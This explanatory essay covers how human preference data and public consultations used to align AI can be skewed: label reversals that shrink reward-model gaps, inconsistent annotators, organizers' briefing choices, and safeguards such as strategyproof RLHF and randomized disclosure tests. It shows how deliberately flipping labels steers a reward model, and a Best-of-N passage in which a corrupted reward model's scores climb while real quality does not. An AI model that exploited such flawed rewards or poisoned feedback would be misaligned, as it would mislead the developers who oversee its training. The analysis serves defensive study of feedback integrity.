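Wu measured the average gap between the scores of the responses people preferred and those they rejected on separate test pairs. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Developers more often check accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

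The earlier log-odds formula explains why the gap shrinks much faster than accuracy falls. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. The reward gap is then log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If 22% of the labels are reversed at random, the observed share drops to about 67%, which halves the gap to 0.69. But the better response still scores higher, so an accuracy test would show no change. In this simple calculation, the gap does not change sign until half of the labels are wrong.

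A smaller gap can still affect what a system does. Wu generated 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, and judged the choice with a model trained on the original labels. When half of the reward model's training labels were reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones. But the faulty model's scores kept rising as it chose from more candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

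It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the two responses had the closest scores, the gap almost disappeared in both models. Reversing the 30% with the clearest differences did much less damage. Wu argues that a swap is also most likely to succeed on close comparisons. The evidence for this comes from the language-model judges, not the human participants. The judges accepted false claims more often when their first preference was weak.

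These figures don't show how many labels an elicitor would have to change to steer a model, because random errors partly cancel out, while an elicitor would push labels in one direction. In the earlier medical example, 30% of fully informed labels favor the assistant's advice over a referral to a doctor, which gives a reward gap of −0.85. Reversing 20% of all the labels at random raises that share to 38% and narrows the gap to −0.49, so the referral still ranks first. If an elicitor instead changes the same number of labels from referral to advice, the share reaches 50% and the gap disappears, so changing one more label would put the advice ahead.

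## Observation: existing preference data and public consultations on AI

In the experiments on labelers, researchers decided what each group saw and could compare the groups' answers. Most preference datasets and public consultations don't allow this comparison, because everyone received the same instructions or briefing. Researchers can still check whether people give the same answer twice. They can also examine what an organizer asked, what it told people first and which answers it left out.

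### Annotators who judge the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two RLHF datasets for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, people score replies from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

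Both figures call for cautious interpretation. In a check on a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs from PRISM, the rate was 55%. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and four of these differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its students. The detailed results imply that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, annotators gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected careful annotators to do.

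The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a better test.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Annotators whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

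Individual scores were about equally unstable for the app and the reactor. On the app question, people moved in both directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out and the average barely moved. On the reactor question, the first wording raised the average by 15 points. An elicitor who wants to shift a population's answer needs changes that mostly go in one direction, as they did for the reactor. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and an engineer might see a real difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

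Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of wording in a survey where 15 participants each scored two pairs of equivalent prompts adapted from PluriHarms. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. The survey suggests that wording can matter for some prompts, but it is too small to show how often.

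### From no attitude to a genuine preference

PRISM contains 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference to report | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
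| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question received 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference that has not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 | 1 |

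The same person could find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. A developer learns something about what that person cares about from either reaction, but nothing from the scores for "Hello".

The counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classed as non-attitudes. The 44 cases were chosen because the scores disagreed, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

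To find unstable answers in new data, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or ask about the same value through different items. At $0.50 per label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each annotator should see at least 15 to 20 repeated items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat.

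These checks cannot detect annotators who consistently understand the question differently. One person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both will pass. The checks can identify answers that would be easy to steer, but not answers that someone has already steered. A panelist who has seen the assistant pass the health agency's exam will say yes today and again next week, under either wording. A convincing briefing might make answers more consistent. The checks also depend on the stored labels being the ones people chose, and in Wu's experiment most people did not correct a swapped label.

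### When inconsistent annotators lean one way

Unstable answers would do less damage if they were unstable in every direction. To test this in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they computed

inconsistency ratio = variance of the scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of that person's scores drawn at random

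A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores for related prompts are no more alike than a random selection of their scores. Most annotators averaged below 1. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

The average score is 13.2 points higher for the more consistent half of annotators than for the less consistent half. If the halves are of equal size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points. The paper's summary instead says that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts the average by over 13 points.

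The researchers estimated the effect on majority labels by simulation. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them gave a harm score above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the majority on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The main text puts the effect of filtering at 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix does not explain how these counts lead to that figure. The counts still show that a developer can change some majority labels by choosing whose answers to keep, without showing annotators anything new.

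It is less clear that the developer should keep only the consistent annotators. Suppose one annotator scores every prompt about self-harm at 95, while another gives 10 to a prompt from someone who wants to avoid the risks and 90 to a prompt from someone who asks for methods. The second annotator's scores vary more within the theme, but that annotator may be paying more attention to the differences between prompts. Annotators of the first kind also give higher harm scores on average, so they could produce part of the correlation even if nobody was careless. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different people.

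### Annotators under strain

An annotator's answers might also depend on working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people under sustained distress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort over those that move on to practical help. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses.

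Their model shows why such an effect would survive in a large dataset. If a share f of labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of picking the comforting reply by δ, the overall share of labels for that reply rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With the penalty τ set at 0.1, as in the earlier medical example, a model that originally gave the comforting reply half the time would give it about 77% of the time. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or δ.

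Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift. Annotators who share an employer and a schedule may also give correlated answers, which makes the shift harder to measure. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data would be only as precise as answers from 48 independent people.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for comforting replies should grow with their exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires records that companies keep private. Outsiders can test some of the predictions about trained models. One is that comforting language should increase most on prompts about grief or loneliness and least on factual questions.

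A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, using 200 prompts and five responses to each. It would test only whether the proposed measures work. It could not show that strain caused a difference, partly because GPT-4o, another language model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training.

If the hypothesis is right, an employer could change people's labels by changing their shifts or the material they read beforehand, even if the change gave them no information about the options they compare.

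### How the format of a consultation shapes the answer

Public consultations differ from labeling work because organizers often want people to learn something before they answer. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. An ordinary poll collects quick reactions to fixed options. Even in a deliberative poll, the organizer decides which options people compare. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan used to gather views on regulating Uber, participants write their own short statements and vote on one another's.

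Even when participants write the options, the organizer still influences the result by choosing how to combine the votes. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support statement B. If the parties are equally large, A has 45% support overall and B has 32.5%. But a "bridging" rule, which scores statements by their support across groups, ranks B higher because B has at least 30% support in each party, while A has only 10% among Republicans. The organizer can therefore change which statement represents the public by choosing a different rule.

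Some of the votes may also be predictions. Most participants vote on only a small share of the statements. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, predicts the missing votes with a statistical model whose reported accuracy is 75% to 80%.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, used Polis to collect principles for a language model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants were roughly representative of the US public. The instructions told them that AI researchers were running the process and wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Participants therefore knew that they were proposing rules for an AI. Similar knowledge changed people's choices in the ultimatum game.

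The organizers began with "seed statements" to show the first participants what a suitable contribution looked like. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the choice of seeds as inherently subjective but unlikely to have materially affected the outcome. Participants' contributions brought the total to 275 statements after moderation, and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

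That argument is about how many people saw the seeds, but the seeds could also have influenced what the first participants wrote, and those statements may have influenced later participants. Running the same process with two different sets of seeds would show whether this matters. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that the seeds steered the result, and the claim that they did not rests only on argument.

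The organizers also edited and removed statements, using criteria they had set in advance based on existing Polis guidelines. They rewrote "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users." They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. They also removed a statement that the AI should keep up with current events, because that would require more than a change to its principles.

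These removals make sense if the aim is to write principles that developers can use in training, but they mean the final votes cannot show how many people wanted an AI to report crimes. What counts as feasible may change, since an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf might be able to file such a report. Publishing the removed statements with the reasons lets readers distinguish what the public did not want from what the organizers did not ask it to vote on.

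Anthropic removed duplicates from the resulting principles, adapted them slightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one of the principles to train a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues rank consultations by how much power they transfer, from level 0, where an organization decides alone, to level 5. They say this process informed the model's development, which fits level 1. At that level, the organization decides when to consult, what to ask and how to interpret the result.

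### Deliberative forums run with Meta

In October 2023, Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioral science to public policy, says it designed and ran the forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organizers surveyed them before and after they deliberated. James Fishkin, who introduced deliberative polling, contributed to the full report (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

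The lab's announcement, *Navigating the Future of AI*, describes the participants as scientific samples. Good sampling makes it harder for a sponsor to get a favorable result by choosing sympathetic participants, but it doesn't protect against a one-sided briefing, which would affect a representative sample as easily as any other. The division of work among Meta, the consultancy and the university also doesn't establish who wrote, reviewed or had final authority over the briefing material.

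In Meta's own account, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), participants were to discuss principles for generative AI chatbots, and Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. The trade publication Social Media Today reports that one result Meta highlighted was that a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. A result like this describes participants' opinions but not how much the forum had changed them. If 55% of participants held this view at the end, the share at the start might have been 40% or 70%.

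Meta and the Stanford lab held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents. According to the lab's 2025 results analysis, participants discussed two questions: "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" and how agents and users should interact. The first question presupposes that agents will provide such experiences. Someone who would rather they did not must first challenge the question, and how hard that is depends on the proposals and the discussion. The wording alone is not evidence that it changed anyone's answer, or that anyone intended it to.

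Ovadya and colleagues call Meta's forums and Collective Constitutional AI imperfect but promising first steps. Three of them, including Revel, work at Meta or Remesh, so this assessment comes partly from people close to the work.

### Why a change after a briefing is ambiguous

People's opinions can change after a briefing because they learned something useful, because the organizer chose what they learned, or both. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, favor the first explanation. They cite studies in which participants in deliberative forums learn more facts and adopt more moderate positions, and they attribute these changes to reflection rather than pressure to conform.

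Participants can gain knowledge and still be steered, because the facts they learn may be ones an organizer selected, such as the health agency's exam result. Enríquez and colleagues also list "correlation neglect", the tendency to treat overlapping sources as independent, among the obstacles to good deliberation. Suppose a briefing contains only true statements but reports the same exam result in three articles. A panelist who counts the result once raises her probability that the assistant is reliable from 40% to 55%, while one who counts it three times raises hers from 40% to 80%.

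A control group that skips the briefing would show whether the briefing caused a change, but not whether the organizer had selected the evidence to produce it. The agency's before and after surveys would show the panel going from no approval to full approval whether the assistant passed the exam, passed the stricter test with patients or was proven reliable. Observers of a single consultation see only one signal, so they can't tell which rule produced it.

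Many consultations could reveal more if someone later found out which assistants were reliable. A smaller share of the assistants that panels approve would turn out to be reliable if agencies used the exam than if they used the patient conversations. This follow-up is possible for a question of fact, such as whether medical advice was sound, but much harder for a question such as how personal an AI agent should be, where people may still disagree even when they know all the facts.

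Even a long record of this kind would not reveal the agency's motive, because the panel would give the same answers whether the agency chose the exam because it wanted approval, because the exam was cheaper, or because it sincerely considered exams the best measure of medical knowledge. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as documents showing which other tests the agency considered and why it rejected them. Proposals for neutral briefings and outside audits are meant to make that evidence available.

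## Safeguards: limits on what an elicitor can steer

To judge whether an agency steered its panel, an auditor has to compare the panel's answer with a benchmark. The usual benchmark in the theory is full disclosure, but others can lead to different verdicts on the same briefing.

### What counts as unsteered

The single panelist has a prior of 30% and an approval threshold of 50%, and the agency's best test gets a yes from her 60% of the time. The table shows how much of this counts as steering under three benchmarks. The last benchmark assumes she can find out for herself, at some cost, whether the assistant is reliable. A yes is worth 1 to her if the assistant is reliable and −1 if it is not, and a no is worth 0, so she will accept a cost of up to 0.3 to find out.

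| Benchmark | How often she says yes | Steering by the agency's best test |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 30% | 30 points |
| No intervention | 0% | 60 points |
| Her own research, if it costs less than 0.3 | 30% | 30 points |
| Her own research, if it costs more than 0.3 | 0% | 60 points |

Full disclosure is a limited safeguard because often nobody knows the true state of the world, and the elicitor can disclose only the evidence it has. Respondents may also be unable to use all of that evidence. In Guo and Spiess's study, a simulated home buyer made larger errors when given all 43 features than when given ten well-chosen ones.

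Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use a version of the no-intervention benchmark to limit how far AI systems may shape people's preferences. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and cap both the total difference over time and the difference at any one step. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction, because respecting those preferences may require leaving the harm in place. On the panel, this benchmark would count even telling the whole truth as 30 points of influence. Asking a question is also an intervention. For example, Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent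 mortality rate.

They also propose that a system should not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. This rule would not stop the agency, because the agency's best test lowers the panelist's average squared error about the assistant from 0.21 to 0.15. No honest signal can raise that average for a rational respondent with an accurate prior.

Under the third benchmark, respondents decide what is worth knowing, but the result depends on how much time and effort it takes them to learn it. A retired doctor and a parent working nights may want the same things and still give different "unsteered" answers. An elicitor could also make learning harder by burying the evidence in a long report.

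Any benchmark gives the elicitor a reason to correct answers that fall short of it. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind such corrections correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. An agency could, for example, write a quiz about the assistant and discard the "no" votes of panelists who fail it. Choosing the benchmark before anyone answers, and publishing the uncorrected results next to the corrected ones, would make such abuse harder to hide.

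### Why ordinary votes reveal little

Camara and colleagues study how to find out what people would want if they had done the research. A planner samples people from a large population. The people sampled don't yet know what a product or policy is worth to them, but each can find out at some finite cost. The planner knows neither these costs nor how values vary across the population.

An ordinary vote gives people little reason to learn. Suppose 101 people vote on an assistant that is equally likely to gain or cost a given voter $10, and finding out which would take her $1 worth of time. Her vote matters only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time if each is equally likely to vote either way. In that case, knowing whether she would gain or lose is worth $5 to her on average, so learning is worth about 40 cents overall, less than the $1 of time it takes. She also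 has no reason to count the benefit that a better-informed vote would bring to others. If she stays uninformed, she may vote strategically, based on what an even split would imply about whether she would gain or lose.

Researchers who want to know how much people value a product often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism. Each person states the most she would pay, and a computer draws a random price. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her figure. Her figure affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by stating what she expects the product to be worth to her.

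Honest answers of this kind can still mislead the planner. In an example that Camara and colleagues use, the product is worth $1 to half the population and nothing to the rest, so the average is always 50 cents. Suppose everyone sees a free demonstration. Half the time it goes well for everybody, and otherwise it goes well only for people who would really benefit. Viewers can't tell which is happening. Someone for whom it goes well puts her chance of benefiting at

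0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

and states 67 cents, while someone for whom it goes badly states zero. The average answer is therefore 67 cents if the demonstration went well for everybody and about 33 cents otherwise. The planner would have got a better estimate by asking people before they saw anything.

### Betting on other people's answers

Before the BDM mechanism, Camara and colleagues add a stage in which each person predicts the average answer the others will give. The planner pays more for accurate predictions, using a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people do best by reporting what they believe.

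In a scaled-up version of one of their examples, the assistant's value to a person is the sum of a common part ($0 or $10, the same for everyone) and a personal part (−$10 or +$10). The four combinations are equally likely. A day of testing would tell her the total but take time she values at $30. If the BDM price is equally likely to fall anywhere between −$10 and $20, testing would improve her purchase by only about $2 on average, so she doesn't test and states her expected value, $5.

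Now the planner also pays her $50 minus twice the squared error of her prediction. Suppose she expects the others to test. In a large sample, their average answer will be close to the common part, $0 or $10. If she doesn't test, her best prediction is $5, which has a squared error of 25 and earns her nothing. If she tests, she can infer that the common part is $0 from a total of −$10 or $10, and that it is $10 from a total of $0 or $20. She then earns about $50, which is more than the test costs. Everyone tests and states their true value, so the planner learns the population's average.

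The bonus rewards people for learning about others, although the planner wants them to learn about themselves. It works because shared errors make the average answer hard to predict. With a large enough bonus, people keep learning until their remaining errors are almost unrelated, and unrelated errors cancel out in a large sample. If people's values had no common part, nobody would need to learn more, since the errors of uninformed people would already cancel out.

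The bonus can also fail. If she expects nobody to test, she can predict without testing that everyone will state $5. Camara and colleagues prove that even in bad equilibria like this one, the estimate from a large sample is no worse than the best guess based on what people knew beforehand. BDM alone does not guarantee that, as the demonstration example shows. Giving people free hints sometimes removes the bad equilibrium. If everyone knew from the start whether the assistant was worth less than nothing to them, the average answer would depend on the common part even if nobody tested, so predicting it would again be worth the effort.

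### What betting can and cannot identify

This method identifies the population's average value. Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can give a similar guarantee in all equilibria for statistics that depend on how widely values are spread, such as how many people would buy at a given price.

Suppose half of the population would gain some amount from the product and the other half would lose the same amount. Uninformed people state $0 whatever the amount is. Knowing one person's value doesn't help predict anyone else's, so betting gives nobody a reason to learn. At a price of $5, half of the population would buy if the amount is $10 and nobody would if it is $3, but uninformed people give the same answer in both cases. An approval rate also measures the share of people whose value is above a threshold, so the figure that most polls report is harder to recover than the average strength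 of preference.

A planner choosing between two options for the whole group needs to know only the average value. For the case where everyone gains or loses the same amount and people either learn their value fully or not at all, Camara and colleagues propose an ordinary majority vote in which people first predict the vote share. The planner pays only for predictions. With a small probability, one randomly chosen voter decides the outcome, so every vote has some chance of mattering. Paying for predictions also makes people vote sincerely. A voter who thinks the vote share is related to her own value can earn more by learning that value, and once she knows it, finding out that the other votes were evenly split would not change her view of it. Outside this case, their mechanism requires payments for votes.

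The guarantees hold only for large samples and may require enormous bonuses, because the planner doesn't know how much learning costs. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same prior. Camara and colleagues leave testing the mechanisms on real people to future work.

The most important assumption for steering is that people can discover their own values and that nobody else has relevant information they cannot get. A panel that can learn about an assistant only from the agency violates this assumption. If all panelists see the same passing result, each expects everyone to say yes and can collect the full bonus without asking what the agency left out.

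### Rival sources of information

Another source may be able to supply what the agency left out. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the theory of a single elicitor to several providers of information. The providers choose their tests simultaneously, and the respondent knows which tests they chose. Each provider sees its own result and can prove it to the respondent. A provider can always add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it, so an outcome is stable only if no provider would prefer the respondent to know more.

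Suppose a patients' group that wants the panelist to say no can also commission tests. After a pass on the agency's best test, her posterior is exactly 50%, so a little more bad news would turn her yes into a no, and the group gains by running a test that might produce it. The group has a reason to add information whenever her posterior is at least 50% but below 100%, and the agency has a reason to do so whenever it is above 0% but below 50%. One side therefore has a reason to add information until she is certain, so the result is full disclosure. She is then right every time, compared with 70% of the time when the agency was the only provider.

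In Gentzkow and Kamenica's general method, an outcome is an equilibrium only if each provider's payoff equals its concave envelope at every posterior the outcome produces. The agency's payoff does so at 0% and from 50% up, and the patients' group's does so below 50% and at 100%. Only 0% and 100% satisfy the condition for both, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome in this example. The same is true in general if some of the providers have directly opposed interests and their payoffs are far enough from straight lines.

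Adding a provider with the same aim as the agency may change nothing. If the second provider is the assistant's manufacturer, which also wants a yes, the agency's best test is still an equilibrium, although more informative outcomes are also equilibria. Even providers with opposing aims may reveal nothing if their payoffs are linear in the panelist's belief, for example if the panelist states a probability and both sides care only about its average.

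The theory also assumes that tests are free and that each provider can run any test it likes, which a patients' group with no access to the assistant can't do. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies providers who can disclose information only about their own proposals, as companies bidding for a contract might. It shows that each provider reveals more as the number of providers grows, but that they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many providers.

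In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, respondents who faced two competing elicitors earned more than those who faced one, and the elicitor who moved first used noisy signals less often. The two elicitors still did not reveal everything. Competition seems useful mainly when the rival has an opposing interest and access to the evidence, so a consultation gains more from one such rival than from several experts who share the elicitor's interest.

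### Safeguards against misreporting

Other proposals try to ensure that respondents answer truthfully. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three evaluators rate a reply from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6 each. If the developer takes the average, her honest 3 produces a 5, while a false 0 produces a 4, which is closer to the 3 she wants. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by lying and the median is strategyproof here.

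Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for training on diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In one example, a system chooses between two actions. Action A is worth 1/2 to each of two labelers, and action B is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. A has the higher total, so the system should choose it. But the learning algorithm scores actions by their features, and the first labeler can pretend to dislike a feature that only A has. This lowers A's apparent value to her from 1/2 to 0, so the system picks B and she gains 1/4.

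They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labelers. The reason is a classic result in voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options.

Their own algorithm avoids this limit by giving up exact strategyproofness and restricting the kinds of problem it handles. It estimates each labeler's reward parameters separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each parameter. It then picks the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins. The upper bound on what a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

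Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a good payment scheme for annotators should have, one of which rules out equilibria where annotators answer without informing themselves. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but say only that they hope to prove it has all three properties.

None of this prevents an elicitor from steering people who answer truthfully. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a truthful labeler answers according to a fixed reward function that does not depend on what she has seen or believes. Suppose three annotators would rate a piece of unsound medical advice 2, 3 and 4 if fully informed. If they instead learn that it passed a lenient check, they honestly rate it 6, 7 and 8, and the median rises from 3 to 7. A median does offer some protection if the elicitor can mislead only a minority. If only the third annotator is misled and gives a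 10 instead of a 4, the average rises from 3 to 5, but the median stays at 3.

Payments for agreement could even make steering more effective. Camara and colleagues describe peer prediction methods, which typically reward people when their answers correlate with those of others. Annotators who saw the same misleading briefing will tend to agree, so one who checked the facts and disagreed could earn less.

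### Measuring the gap

The most direct way to measure how much a briefing steers people is to give it to only some of them. The organizer randomly assigns respondents to the designed briefing or to full disclosure, which in practice means all the relevant evidence it holds. Everyone answers the same question, and the organizer reports both results and the gap between them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the difference in material.

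The organizer should also publish its briefing rule before anyone answers, including what evidence exists, how it chose what to show and which tests it decided not to run. Publication alone is weak protection, because people often don't account for how the evidence they see was selected.

To detect a gap between two shares p₁ and p₂ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, each group needs about

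n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

respondents. If 50% say yes under full disclosure and 60% after the designed briefing, this gives

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

so the test needs 770 people in total.

| Yes under full disclosure | Yes after designed briefing | Chance of detecting the gap | Respondents per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 385 |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 515 |
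| 30% | 40% | 80% | about 350 |
| 50% | 55% | 80% | about 1,560 |

The groups don't have to be the same size. A poll of 2,200 people could detect the 10-point gap equally well with only 220 of them in the full disclosure group.

These figures assume that answers are independent. If respondents deliberate in groups of 12 and answers within a group correlate at 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, to about 600 per condition. If each person in a labeling project gives 50 labels and labels from the same person correlate at 0.1, each condition needs about 2,270 labels, or 46 people.

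The organizer should also report a margin of error. With 385 people per group, the margin is about seven points either way, so a measured gap of four points is compatible with both no steering and a gap of more than ten points.

Steering can also go undetected in a single consultation. If the agency uses its best test on the panel with a prior of 30%, the two groups answer differently only when an unreliable assistant passes, which happens 30% of the time. Everyone who saw the designed briefing then says yes, and everyone who learned the truth says no. In the other 70% of cases the gap is zero, although the agency is using the same rule. A labeling project can average the gap over many questions, but for a single consultation, outsiders need the published rule to work out what the briefing would have done in other cases.

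Full disclosure can also overwhelm people, and then the gap reflects the amount of reading as well as the selection of information. A third group that reads a short summary by an independent author would help separate the two effects.

Finally, the test cannot reveal evidence that nobody collected. If the health agency tests the assistant only on exam questions, never on patients, both groups see the same exam result and the gap is zero. The published rule would at least show that the agency had skipped the harder test on patients. An organizer could also give a critic the money and access to run that patient test before the panel meets.
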